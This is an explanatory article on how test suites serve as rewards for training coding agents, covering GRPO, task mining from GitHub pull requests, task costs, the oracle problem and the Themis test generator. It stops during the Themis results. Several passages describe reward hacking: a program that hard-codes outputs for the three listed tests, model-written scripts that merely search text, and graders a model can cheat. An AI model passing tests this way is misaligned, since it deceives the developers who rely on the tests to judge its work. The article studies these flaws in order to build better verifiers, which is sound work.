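# Scarce Test-Based Rewards in Training Coding Agents, and the Limits of Self-Refinement Without Tests

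## How a test becomes a reward

A coding model is a language model that writes programs. A coding agent is a coding model that works in a loop, reading files, editing them, running commands and reading the output until it submits a result. Developers train both in stages. The model first learns to predict text, much of it code, and then usually learns to imitate worked examples. Developers then apply reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, and some procedure gives the attempt a numerical score, called the reward. The training software then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

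Programming suits this last stage because a computer can run an attempt and check the result without waiting for a person. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on a recent model, makes this point but adds that tests may miss behaviour the task required and may reject valid work. Both faults do more damage in training than in a one-off check, because training pushes the model towards whatever earns the reward.

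This approach is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term from *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for training open language models. Earlier practice took the reward from a reward model, a second neural network that estimates how much people would like an answer. *Tulu 3* replaced the reward model with a function that checks whether an answer is correct. An answer earned a fixed number of points (ten in its runs) if it passed the check, and nothing otherwise. A verifier is any procedure that takes a piece of work and returns a verdict for use as a reward. For code, the verifier is normally a test suite, a set of checks that run a program and compare its behaviour with what is expected.

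### One small task

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) presented Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, and 164 hand-written problems for measuring it. One problem is to write a function that takes a non-empty list of whole numbers and returns the sum of the odd elements in even positions. The problem statement includes three examples, which can serve here as a small test suite.

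Attempt A adds up the odd elements in even positions, counting positions from zero. Attempt B adds up all the elements in even positions, whether or not they are odd.

| Input | Expected | Attempt A | Attempt B |
|---|---|---|---|
| [5, 8, 7, 1] | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| [3, 3, 3, 3, 3] | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| [30, 13, 24, 321] | 0 | 0 | 54 |

To get these results, the training software needs an environment, which is a runnable copy of the software and its dependencies where an agent can act and a checker can run the agent's work. Here a Python interpreter is enough. Chen and colleagues isolated theirs from the host machine and the network because nobody had vetted the programs the model wrote. The common scoring rule is all or nothing, so attempt A earns 1 and attempt B earns 0, even though B passed two of the three checks. If the problem's author had stopped after two examples, B would also have earned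 1.

A test's expected values come from an oracle, which is whatever supplies the correct behaviour for a given input. In this case, the oracle was the person who wrote the problem. Another common oracle is a reference solution, which people accept as correct and run on an input to record the expected output. The oracle also settles what the prose leaves open. The problem's one-sentence description doesn't specify whether positions start at zero or one, and counting from one would make the first answer 1 instead of 12. *CodeMidas* (2026), which trains agents on synthesized tests, treats the oracle as a condition for reliable rewards, and supplying one where none exists is itself hard.

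### Why a program has to run

A maths exercise needs much less machinery because it has one right answer, which is short enough to write down. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes 26,000 maths problems with a stored answer for each. The model puts its final answer in a set format, a rule compares it with the stored one, and the reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Such a rule can make small mistakes. Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers* that a checker that compares strings may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers.

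Attempt A has no such canonical form. It could be a loop, a one-line expression or a chain of helper functions, and these versions might share hardly any text while behaving identically. Chen and colleagues gave this as the basic reason to run tests instead of comparing programs with a reference. They also checked how bad the comparison would be. They scored Codex's programs by BLEU, a measure of textual overlap, against the reference solutions, and the scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily. Wrong programs often scored higher than right ones. (Text similarity has not vanished as a reward, all the same: *CodeMidas* cites SWE-RL, a 2025 system that rewards an agent for producing a change similar to the reference.)

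So the checker has to look at the program's behaviour, which should be correct on every possible input. There are infinitely many lists of whole numbers, and the miniature suite tests three. Passing shows only that the program works on the inputs somebody thought to include, whereas matching a stored answer settles a maths question. Some maths is also hard to check, and DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training data for that reason. Checking is easy when a problem has a short, unique answer, as most maths exercises do and most programming tasks do not.

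### Tests for a whole repository

Agents mostly work on repositories, the collections of files that make up a software project, rather than on single functions. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard format for such tasks. It collected cases from GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, in which a user had reported a problem and the developers had merged a change that resolved it. It split each change into the edits to the program itself and the tests that the developers had added or altered. The program edits became the reference solution, called the gold patch (a patch is a file that lists lines to add and remove).

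Then they ran the tests twice, once before applying the gold patch and once after. A fail-to-pass test fails the first time and passes the second, so it checks the behaviour the change was meant to produce. A pass-to-pass test passes both times and checks that what already worked still does. In the small task above, suppose a repository already contains attempt B and a user complains about it. The third example is then the fail-to-pass test, and the first two, which B handles correctly, are pass-to-pass tests. In *SWE-bench*, every task has at least one fail-to-pass test, and a median of 51 further tests check that nothing else has broken. The model is given the complaint and the code but not the tests that will grade it.

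An attempt fails if any test in either group fails. As *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) explains, this rule groups together partial fixes, fixes that break something else, and submissions that are not valid patches. In *SWE-World*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2026) use the same rule as a training reward, with r = 1 if and only if all the required tests pass.

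Recent training sets follow this design. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) defines a task as a description, an execution environment and a verifier with both kinds of test. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) uses 1,000 expert-written repository tasks, also with both kinds. The agent never sees the fail-to-pass tests. The pass-to-pass tests come from each repository's own suite and, in about half the tasks, also from hidden tests written by the task's author. In the set's other 700 tasks, the agent must instead produce a concrete result in a running computer system, and the verifier scores the system's final state on several criteria.

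### From eight verdicts to a weight update

A rollout is one complete attempt at a task by the model in training. On its own, a rollout's reward carries little information, since a 0 on a very hard task is no surprise and a 1 on a trivial task is no achievement. The training software needs a baseline. An older and still common method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), gets it from a second network that learns to predict the reward and is often about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) dropped that network and introduced group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which scores each rollout against other rollouts on the same task. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

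$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

where m is the mean of the group's rewards and s is their standard deviation. Take eight rollouts on the small task, of which two pass. (The largest Codex model passed this problem on 17% of tries, so two in eight would have been a slightly lucky draw.) The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, and their mean is 0.25. The squared distances from the mean average 0.1875, so the standard deviation is 0.433. Each pass gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, about +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, about −0.58. These figures use the form of the standard deviation that divides by G, as *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026), a paper on video reasoning, writes it out. Software that divides by G − 1 gives +1.62 and −0.54.

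The model produces text in tokens, each about a word or part of one, and in the basic version of GRPO every token in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the two passing programs and lowers the probability of those in the six failing ones, so even a sensible first line in a failing program becomes less likely. Two restraints keep the update small. Clipping removes the incentive to push a token's probability beyond a set ratio of its old value, and a penalty grows as the model drifts from an earlier copy of itself. The model then attempts new tasks and is updated again. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first model in DeepSeek's report, produced 16 answers to each of 32 questions per step over 10,400 steps. That is about 5.3 million answers, too many for people to grade.

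With rewards of 0 and 1, the advantage of a pass or a failure depends only on p, the share of rollouts that pass. It is √((1 − p)/p) for a pass and −√(p/(1 − p)) for a failure. A lone pass among eight rollouts gets +2.65, while a pass on a task that seven of eight rollouts solve gets only +0.38, so rare successes move the weights most. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) stresses that the spread of rewards within the group drives the update, so a group whose rollouts all pass or all fail contributes nothing.

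Gupta and Joshi list a variant of this recipe, Dr. GRPO, that skips the division by the standard deviation, which would leave +0.75 and −0.25 in the example. The Tulu 3 team used PPO instead.

### When the verdict is wrong

Nothing in the formula refers to whether a program is correct. The r in it is the verifier's verdict, and as Gupta and Joshi put it, "a verifier is not an oracle." Their survey of 58 studies separates the reward that the designer intended from the reward that the verifier actually gives, which leaves four possibilities:

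| | Verifier accepts (reward 1) | Verifier rejects (reward 0) |
|---|---|---|
| **Solution is correct** | Correct acceptance | False negative |
| **Solution is wrong** | False positive | Correct rejection |

The false positive rate is the share of wrong solutions that the verifier accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of correct solutions that it rejects. Each rate is calculated from one row of the table, so neither gives the share of rewards that go to wrong solutions. That share also depends on how often the model succeeds. Suppose a model produces 1,000 rollouts on a hard task, 100 of them correct, and the test suite accepts 5% of wrong programs and rejects 10% of correct ones. The suite rewards 90 correct programs and 45 wrong ones, so a third of the rewards go to wrong code despite the low false positive rate.

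Both errors affect the weight updates. Suppose one of the six failing rollouts is attempt B, and the suite contains only the first two examples. Three of the eight rollouts now pass, so the advantage of a pass drops from +1.73 to +1.29, and attempt B receives the same advantage as the two correct programs. Training then makes the model more likely to write programs that ignore oddness. If the suite instead wrongly fails one of the two correct programs, that program gets −0.38 and the other gets +2.65.

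A model can also produce programs that pass the tests without attempting the task. A function that returns 12, 9 and 0 for the three listed inputs, and anything for other lists, would earn full reward from the miniature suite. Obtaining the reward without doing the intended task is called reward hacking. DeepSeek cited the risk of reward hacking as a reason to avoid neural reward models for reasoning tasks and to rely on fixed rules and test cases, but the function above shows that fixed rules can be hacked too.

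### Changing the model or changing the answer

Running attempt B on the full suite produces a verdict of 0 and a message that the program should have returned 0 on input [30, 13, 24, 321] but returned 54. Training needs only the verdict, which it uses to change the weights, affecting everything the model does afterwards. The model can also read the message as text and use it to write a better version of the same program. This leaves the weights unchanged, so the next task starts from the same model.

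Self-refinement is a loop of this second kind, in which a model revises its own output in response to feedback without changing its weights. *Self-Refine* (2023) draws this contrast with reinforcement learning. In its method, the feedback comes from the model itself and isn't based on tests. How much such a loop can improve code is a separate question from how well test-based training works.

One system can use tests as both feedback and reward. *RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) trained Meta's Llama models on competition problems, with up to three tries at each. A public set of tests ran after every try, and if any failed, the model saw the results before trying again. Once the public tests passed or the tries ran out, a private set ran. The reward was +1 if every test in both sets passed and −1 otherwise, with a small penalty for any reply that contained no valid code. Gehring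 and colleagues kept the sets separate partly for speed and partly because the feedback reveals expected outputs, which a model could learn to copy into its next answer. After training, the larger Llama 3.1 model solved 40.1% of the test problems within three tries, up from 27.5%. Repository work has the same separation, since an agent can run any commands while it works but the reward depends on the hidden test suite run at the end.

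Both uses require somebody to supply tests. *AceCoder* (Zeng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) argued that reinforcement learning had succeeded in maths, while coding models still relied mostly on imitation because reliable rewards and large datasets with trustworthy tests were scarce. The largest such dataset the paper identified had 25,000 problems, taken from well-known programming-contest websites that models had already seen much of in earlier training.

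## Finding tasks that already have tests

Programming contests come with tests, but there are far fewer contest problems than changes to software projects. Developers on GitHub propose a change as a pull request, which other developers review and then merge or reject. Many projects expect a bug fix to include a test that would have caught the bug, so the merged pull request contains both a fix and a test for it, written by someone who knew the code. *SWE-bench* turned such pull requests into a benchmark, with the projects' environments set up by hand. Manual setup is too slow for building training sets, and since 2025 several groups have automated the whole process.

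### From a merged change to a training task

Suppose a date library rejects 29 February. A user opens an issue, GitHub's term for a fault report or a request, and a developer merges a pull request that corrects the date parser and adds a test for leap years. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich et al., 2026) describes an automated pipeline, built at the cloud company Nebius, that turns such pull requests into agent tasks in 20 programming languages.

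The pipeline first searches a public archive of GitHub activity for pull requests whose title or description mentions resolving an issue, because the issue's text will become the task description. It keeps a pull request only if the developers merged it, the project's licence permits reuse and the change adds or alters tests.

Next the pipeline splits the change into a test patch and a solution patch. Edits to files with "test" or "e2e" (short for end-to-end) in their path go into the test patch, and all other edits go into the solution patch, which serves as the reference solution. This rule misses tests written inside the program's own files, which some languages allow, so a later step has to flag those cases.

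The pipeline next builds the environment, which is the hard part. It stores the environment as a Docker image, a packaged snapshot of an operating system, the project and its dependencies. An agent explores the repository, tries to install the project, reads the errors and revises its installation script until the test suite runs. A model also writes a small program that converts the test output, whose format varies between projects, into a list of passes and failures. To save money, the agent develops the installation script once per repository, on the newest candidate task's version, and the pipeline reuses it for every other candidate from that repository.

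Installing a project is hard to automate because no single file lists everything it needs. Cheng, Low and colleagues (2026) explain in *EnvAgent* that the requirements are scattered across instructions for people, package lists, build scripts and the code itself, and that these may contradict each other. A package list can leave out a compiler or a system library. Upgrading one package can fix the current error but cause a conflict elsewhere. Even an environment that starts up may be wrong, because some tests are skipped without warning when an optional package is missing. On 54 repositories, a mix of scientific code and open-source projects, the general coding agents Codex and Claude Code built 23.5 working environments on average. Cheng and colleagues' specialised system built 43.5 but used two to ten times as many tokens.

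Once the environment is set up, the pipeline runs the project's full test suite before and after the fix, as *SWE-bench* did, and discards any candidate without at least one fail-to-pass test. In the invented case, the leap-year test is the fail-to-pass test. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) presented an earlier, Python-only version of the pipeline that also required every test in the test patch to pass after the fix.

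Some tests, which developers call flaky, give different results on identical code because they depend on timing, the network or some other unpredictable condition. Using them in training would make rewards partly random. The V2 pipeline runs each candidate three times and drops it if any result changes.

A runnable task can still have a description too vague for an agent to work from, such as "Dates are broken again," which might be enough for a colleague who knows the history. The pipeline therefore has three language models rate each issue and keeps the task only if all three rate the description adequate. The team tuned this step to avoid discarding good tasks, so many vague ones get through. On 1,699 issues that people had already rated, a single model with the chosen prompt flagged only a tenth of those they had found underspecified, although 83% of its flags were correct.

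### Where the candidates go

Badertdinov and colleagues counted what was left after each filter, which makes it possible to see where the losses occur.

| What the pull request must satisfy | Pull requests left | Share of previous row | Repositories left |
|---|---|---|---|
| (everything collected) | 29,511,758 | | 145,306 |
| Adds or alters tests | 8,593,722 | 29% | 101,958 |
| Resolves a linked issue | 805,598 | 9% | 50,797 |
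| Comes from a suitable repository | 583,809 | 72% | 21,692 |
| Runs, with a fail-to-pass test | 41,349 | 7% | 4,006 |
| Has a clear issue text | 33,049 | 80% | 3,701 |
| Gives the same results three times | 32,079 | 97% | 3,617 |

The pipeline produces one task for every 920 pull requests collected. Requiring tests removes by far the most pull requests, 20.9 million or 71% of the total, but two later steps each remove a larger share of what reaches them. Only about one in 11 of the pull requests with tests also has a linked issue. Even when a pull request has both and comes from a project that looks promising, the attempt to build and run the project yields a runnable task only about 7% of the time.

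Both of the steeper losses depend partly on choices that Badertdinov and colleagues made. When a pull request has no issue, a model can still write a task from the pull request's description and the patch. The team released more than 120,000 extra tasks made this way, using repositories it had already managed to install. However, a description written by someone who has seen the solution may give it away. A model judging 509 of these tasks found inappropriate implementation details in 23% and an explicit solution in 2.4%. The team labels the extra tasks as a larger, less trustworthy resource.

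More installation attempts could also increase the number of repositories built. The pipeline made one attempt per repository, and only about a fifth succeeded. In a trial on 103 tasks with known working setups, the best configuration succeeded 27.1% of the time on one attempt, while at least one of ten attempts succeeded for 62.7% of the tasks. A fixed sequence of steps, with no agent exploring the repository, rose only from 12.1% to 15.7% with ten attempts. The model calls for a single attempt cost about nine cents, or $1,900 for all 21,692 repositories, so ten attempts each would have cost about $19,000 at the same rate. Running the candidates is the bigger job. The pipeline built 583,809 containers, one for each candidate, at an average of 2.71 minutes each, which adds up to about 26,400 machine-hours, or three years on one machine.

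Restricting the work to one language that is easy to handle also helps. The 2025 *SWE-rebench* pipeline, which covered only Python, began with about 450,000 pull requests with linked issues, kept roughly 153,400 after filtering and ended with 21,336 tasks. This was 14% of the filtered candidates, compared with 5.5% in V2. The pipeline also tried up to three installation recipes and made separate recipes for different versions of a project instead of using one for the project's whole history.

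### One agent for each pull request

In *SWE-Universe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a far higher yield from a similar starting point. The group, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen team, collected 33.3 million pull requests from 2021 to 2025. They removed very large changes and pull requests without tests, and prioritized those with a linked issue. About 1 million candidates remained, and 75.9% of attempts to build environments from them succeeded, producing 717,122 environments. Pull requests without issues added another 90,571, bringing the total to 807,693 from nearly 53,000 repositories.

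A building agent runs separately for each pull request. It starts from a repository with the test patch in place, and it has a command line and two special commands that apply and remove the fix. It must install the project and write a script that checks the behaviour in question. The script returns its result as an exit code, the number a program passes to the operating system when it finishes, so the method works for any language. The pipeline runs each submitted script on the faulty version, where it must fail, and on the fixed version, where it must succeed. If either result is wrong, the pipeline tells the agent, which tries again, up to a limit of, for example, 100 turns. On pull requests held back for testing, this loop raised the success rate from 82.6% to 94%.

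A script could pass the before-and-after check without running any of the project's code by searching the source file for the corrected line, which is present only after the fix. Used as a verifier in training, such a script would reward a broken program that contained the expected line and reject a correct fix that was worded differently. So another model call inspects every script, and a script that only searches text counts as a failed attempt.

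Strong models write text-searching scripts often enough to matter. In a trial on 320 pull requests, Claude Opus 4.5 produced scripts that distinguished the two versions in 85.0% of cases, or 77.8% when text-searching scripts counted as failures. The Qwen team trained a smaller, cheaper model on successful builds and used it for the full run. That model reached 78.4% on the stricter measure.

The gap between SWE-Universe's 75.9% and V2's 7% at the equivalent step comes partly from effort and partly from a different standard. V2 makes one attempt per repository, applies the resulting recipe to every candidate, however old, and runs the project's full test suite. SWE-Universe works on each pull request separately and accepts any script that executes the code and distinguishes the version before the fix from the version after it. When the developers' tests are hard to start, the agent may write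 its own. A script that meets this standard can check the fix well but still miss damage elsewhere in the project that a full suite might catch.

Success also varies by language. For each language, the table shows the Qwen model's success rate in the trial, on about 40 pull requests, and the number of environments in the final collection.

| Language | Builds that succeeded in the trial | Environments in the collection |
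|---|---|---|
| Python | 85.4% | 202,302 |
| JavaScript / TypeScript | 84.6% | 175,660 |
| Go | 80.5% | 121,062 |
| Java | 82.5% | 86,105 |
| Rust | 83.3% | 74,180 |
| C / C++ | 57.5% | 37,228 |
| C# | 70.0% | 24,387 |
| Others | 83.7% | 86,769 |

With 40 cases per language, one pull request is worth 2.5 points, so small differences mean little. The low figure for C and C++ is less likely to be noise, because seven of the nine models in the trial did worst there. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 15% in C and C++ and 78% in Python. C and C++ projects tend to have their own build setups, and their scripts are the longest in the collection. They average 46 lines, compared with 19 for Rust, whose standard build tool handles most of the work.

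### The case that tasks are plentiful

Given these numbers, tests may not be scarce at all. The largest contest dataset that *AceCoder* identified in 2025 had 25,000 problems, and SWE-Universe is 32 times as large. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's entire training run had room for 332,800 questions, so a run of that length could use a new SWE-Universe task each time and leave more than half of the collection unused. The tasks also work as a source of reward. When Chen, Zhang and colleagues used them for reinforcement learning on a fairly small Qwen model, its score on a multilingual version of SWE-bench rose from about 32% to 42%.

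Outsiders can also get large numbers of tasks. In July 2026 Prime Intellect, which provides training infrastructure, announced more than 365,000 tasks in a post called *Scaling Agentic RL*. The company took 23 collections that other groups had published, each with its own formats and grading scripts, and put them behind one interface with about 135,000 ready-made images. A researcher can start a test run on one of the collections with a single command. Reconciling the formats had been an obstacle, so the shared interface makes the existing tasks much easier to use.

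For comparison, *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a leading model from the Chinese company Z.ai, describes just over 10,000 software environments for reinforcement learning. Z.ai filtered pairs of issues and pull requests with rules and language models, then used the existing RepoLaunch framework to build environments from thousands of repositories in nine languages. If a leading developer was training on 10,000 environments in February 2026, hundreds of thousands of public ones seem like plenty.

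Demand for tasks has also grown. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a reinforcement learning run of more than 100 million rollouts in four weeks, across software, mathematics, search and other work. That is roughly 19 times as many as in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run. If 100 million rollouts were spread evenly over Prime Intellect's 365,000 tasks, there would be about 270 attempts at each one.

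### How many of them are usable

Many of the 365,000 tasks are poorly suited to training a coding agent. About 137,600 are questions that require searching for information but no programming. Another 28,600 are command-line tasks. Of the roughly 198,000 software tasks, 83,519 come from SWE-smith, which breaks working code on purpose instead of collecting real faults. Excluding those leaves about 115,000, including a few thousand benchmark tasks that developers normally keep out of training so that scores stay meaningful.

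Some of the remaining tasks no longer work. Prime Intellect tested several collections by checking that the reference solution passes and the untouched repository fails. Scale-SWE, a Python collection, fell from 20,181 tasks to 17,202. Multi-SWE, which covers seven other languages or language families, fell from 4,703 to 2,232, in part because its graders marked some tasks as solved when no code had been changed. SWE-rebench V2 fell from 32,079 to 6,275, but the headline total still includes the original 32,079.

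That last figure should be read with caution, because every one of those tasks had given the same results three times on Nebius's machines. Prime Intellect removed whole languages whose images were broken, so much of the loss may come from environments breaking when they move or age, more than from flaws in the underlying tasks. Badertdinov and colleagues themselves warn that outside packages and network resources change or vanish. *daVinci-Env* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller loss for the first SWE-rebench, where about 18,800 of the 21,300 tasks could run their reference solution on the group's own machines. It makes little difference to a researcher whether a task was bad from the start or broke later. In both cases the collection needs maintenance, and the number of usable tasks has to be rechecked after release.

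Tasks that exist are not always available to outside researchers. SWE-Universe, the strongest evidence that tasks are abundant, is not among the 23 collections that Prime Intellect gathered. Fu and colleagues class it with the industrial efforts that have reached scale but "remain opaque with unreleased infrastructure". They also list Scale-SWE as having built 100,000 environments and released about 20,200. The largest collections belong to the companies that made them, and academic groups can use only a fraction of the tasks.

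Tasks are spread unevenly across languages, even in a collection that covers 20 of them. Python and Go make up 42% of SWE-rebench V2, and SWE-Universe has more than five Python tasks for every one in C or C++. The most common languages are mostly those in which projects install easily, which may not be the ones agents most need to practice.

The tasks also cover a narrow range of work. The median V2 task changes 34 lines in three files. Mining pipelines usually discard very large changes. The 2025 *SWE-rebench* capped them at 15 files, and SWE-Universe limited both files and lines. V2 also requires a project to fit in one container, which rules out systems that need several services, an external database or a message queue, as much professional software does. A method that depends on public repositories with permissive licences also cannot use the private code that many developers work on.

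A task can run perfectly and still be too easy or too hard to be useful for training. Fu and colleagues built OpenSWE, a set of 45,320 Python environments, and had a model attempt each task four times. They kept tasks that the model solved once or twice, and about 9,000 environments, one in five, supplied the final training data. Their examples of trivial tasks include an issue that names the file to edit and the exact string to change. Not all the rejected tasks were defective, since a stronger or weaker model would have solved a different set once or twice. But any particular model has far fewer useful tasks than runnable ones, and the number of useful tasks shrinks as the model improves.

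Tasks with trustworthy tests are the hardest to count. The before-and-after check cannot reveal a test that rejects other correct fixes because, as Prime Intellect points out, the original patch passes its own tests by definition. Reflection's procedure shows how much work a developer may now put into finding such flaws. For *Beam*, it pooled tasks it had mined itself, tasks bought from vendors, and tasks from seven open collections, including SWE-rebench V2 and Scale-SWE. Models first checked each task's description, reference solution and tests. In a stricter second review, models judged the task without seeing the reference solution, and one valid objection was enough to reject it. Agents then looked for flaws in the remaining tasks. Where practical, one wrote an alternative solution that fitted the description, to see whether the tests would wrongly reject it, and another wrote incomplete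 solutions to see whether they would pass. Reflection discarded every task that failed. It also considered open collections of command-line tasks but used none because they did not meet its standard.

### What a task costs

The lowest cost figures cover only part of the work. Installing repositories for V2's 32,079 tasks cost $1,900, or about six cents a task, but that excludes the 26,400 machine-hours, the models that judged the issues, storage and staff.

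Fu and colleagues spent $891,000 building 45,320 environments, or about $20 each. To do this, they ran agents on about 572,000 pull requests, using 64 machines for around two weeks. They spent another $576,000 having a model attempt the tasks and selecting those of suitable difficulty. This left 9,000 environments at a total cost of $1.47 million, or about $163 each, roughly eight times the cost before selection. The $163 figure somewhat overstates the cost of an environment, because the money also paid for some 13,000 successful attempts that the group used as worked examples for training.

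Companies that commission tasks pay more. Around the start of 2026, Barber and Denain gathered views for the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI from 18 people at AI developers and at firms that sell them training environments. Several said a task usually costs $200 to $2,000, and that an especially complex software engineering task can cost $20,000, though this is rare. Two founders separately said that exclusive rights cost four to five times as much. These figures are reliable only to an order of magnitude, because they are recollections from people in a secretive market and cover office work as well as code. At $200 to $2,000 each, 10,000 tasks would cost between $2 million and $20 million.

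Buyers could mine GitHub for a fraction of that. Many of them pay anyway, perhaps because they worry about quality. The people Barber and Denain interviewed worried most about graders that a model can cheat, and one founder called maintaining quality while scaling "the number one bottleneck". Barber and Denain also cite an estimate by Mechanize, a company that builds such environments, that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing per task during reinforcement learning. By that estimate, a developer who trains on a free task with a faulty test wastes more money on computing than a sound task would usually cost to buy.

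## Writing tests where none exist

Most code comes without usable tests. Most pull requests don't add or change tests, and contest websites keep most of theirs private. Developers who want to train on this code have to supply the tests, which in practice means having a model write them. It is usually easy to get inputs for these tests but harder to determine the correct output for each one.

### The oracle problem

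*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of research on model-written tests, illustrates the difficulty with a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. A random number generator can supply a million years to test, but not the correct output for each. To tell whether false is the right output for 1900, the tester must already know that a year divisible by 100 is not a leap year unless it is also divisible by 400.

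Software testers have known for decades that they can't always tell whether a program's output is right, a difficulty they call the oracle problem. In *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982), the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker examined the "oracle assumption", the belief that testers always can. *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (2022) explains that the assumption fails for programs such as compilers, simulators and search engines, whose output is so complex that a way to check it (an oracle) may not exist or may be impractical to use.

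A 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, sorted the known responses to the problem into four groups, as listed in *Production Monitoring to Improve Test Suites* (2020). A written specification can serve as the oracle. A tester can derive one from other evidence, such as an earlier version of the program. A test can also check for behaviour that is wrong in any program, such as a crash. In the fourth group, there is no automated oracle and a person has to judge. *Testing Medical Rules Web Services in Practice* (2024) describes such a case. Its tools could send random inputs to a service that applies medical rules, and each rule returned a pass, a failure, a warning or "not applied", but nobody could say which result was right for a random input.

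Testers often settle for a partial oracle, which detects some errors and misses others. According to *Retromorphic Testing* (2023), the two best-known kinds are differential testing, which compares programs that should agree, and metamorphic testing, which checks a relation that must hold between several outputs of one program. In the earlier task of adding up the odd elements in even positions, appending an even number to the list never changes the correct answer. Attempt B, the program that ignores oddness, returns 12 for [5, 8, 7, 1] and 14 for [5, 8, 7, 1, 2], so the tester can tell that at least one of its answers is wrong without knowing the correct answer. But a program that returns 12 for every list also satisfies the relation. *The proposal of a novel software testing framework* (2014) points out that building a perfect oracle would be as hard as building the original software.

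One correct output may not be enough to test a program, because some problems have several correct answers. One contest problem asks for two whole numbers in a given range such that the first divides the second. For the range 3 to 12, a reference solution might print 3 and 6. The answer 4 and 12 is also correct, but a test that compares it with the stored output would reject it. The test suite needs a checker, a small program that determines whether an answer meets the conditions, which here takes one division.

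*HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) found that 25.4% of the problems in its contest collection needed a special checker, and *Klear-CodeTest* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar share for the contest site Codeforces. A model can write the checker, but not reliably. For 700 problems that needed one, the *Klear-CodeTest* pipeline produced an acceptable checker for 334 on the first pass and for 426 after a second pass reviewed and repaired the code. "Acceptable" meant a pass rate above 95% on 100 generated tests.

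### Themis and the candy boxes

Contest problems avoid the worst of the oracle problem because many of them have an accepted solution, but they often lack enough tests. *Themis* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, AAAI 2026) generates the missing tests and demonstrates the method on a puzzle about candy.

Tanya stands at one of the boxes in a row. Each box holds candies of one colour, red, green or blue. Moving to a neighbouring box takes a second, and eating everything in a box takes no time. Each box she eats from must hold more candies than the previous box she ate from and must have a different colour. The program has to find the shortest time in which she can eat at least k candies, or print −1 if she can't. In the sample, five boxes hold 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 candies, coloured red, green, blue, red and red, and Tanya starts at box 3 wanting 10. She moves to box 2 and eats 2 candies, returns to box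 3 and eats 3, then moves to box 5 and eats 5. The whole route takes four seconds.

The puzzle allows at most 50 boxes, with at most 50 candies in each, but there are still more than 10¹¹³ possible inputs. This is far too many to try, so a test writer has to choose inputs on which wrong programs are likely to fail.

Themis first has a language model turn the puzzle's input rules into a program called the validator. The validator parses an input and checks, for example, that there are 1 to 50 boxes, that the starting box exists, and that every box has 1 to 50 candies. The model then writes a second program, the generator, which produces three kinds of input. Basic inputs are random rows of boxes. Corner inputs are at the limits of the rules, such as a single box with one candy, or 50 green boxes with one candy each and a target of 2,000. Complex inputs are meant to make plausible but wrong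 programs fail. Having the model write a generator works better than having it write the inputs directly, because a short program can produce long inputs without mistakes.

Next, the validator discards inputs that break the rules. In Ye and colleagues' trials, it discarded between a quarter and a half of the generated tests, depending on the model. The pipeline then runs the accepted solution on each remaining input and records what the solution prints as the expected output, so the language model never has to solve the puzzle.

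The last step shrinks the suite, because it may run millions of times during training. Models of different sizes, told to imitate programmers of different skill levels, write wrong or slow solutions. Themis keeps tests that catch these solutions, along with tests that have the longest and shortest inputs, and adds a random selection of the others. This cuts the suite to about a fifth of its size, or around 20 tests.

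A weakness in the published generator shows why the choice of inputs matters. It picks the target k at random between 1 and 2,000, but Tanya can never eat more than 1 + 2 + … + 50 = 1,275 candies, because each box must hold more than the last. Every higher target has the answer −1, so a program that always prints −1 would pass more than a third of the basic inputs. The complex inputs and the selection step have to make up for this.

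### How much the new tests helped

Ye and colleagues measured each suite by the share of deliberately wrong programs it caught. When DeepSeek-R1 wrote the validators and generators, the pipeline produced tests for 92.1% of problems. The full suites caught 95.6% of the wrong programs, the reduced suites 94.7%, and the dataset's original tests 89.3%. These figures don't show whether the tests also reject correct programs. The wrong programs also came from the same procedure Themis uses when choosing which tests to keep, which may inflate the reduced suites' score.

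The original tests came from a checked version of TACO, which *AceCoder* had named as the largest contest collection with tests. Ye and colleagues say about 4,000 of its problems have five tests or fewer, but their histogram shows 4,884 out of 12,303, including 3,322 with only one test. After Themis, every problem had at least 16 tests, and the average was 107.

The group then used reinforcement learning to train four versions of a small Qwen model, once with TACO's tests and once with the new ones. The scores below are averages over three coding benchmarks.

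| Model | Before training | Original tests | Themis tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.1 | 52.7 | 53.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 52.9 | 55.3 | 57.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 42.6 | 54.9 | 55.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 57.2 | 57.9 | 59.4 |

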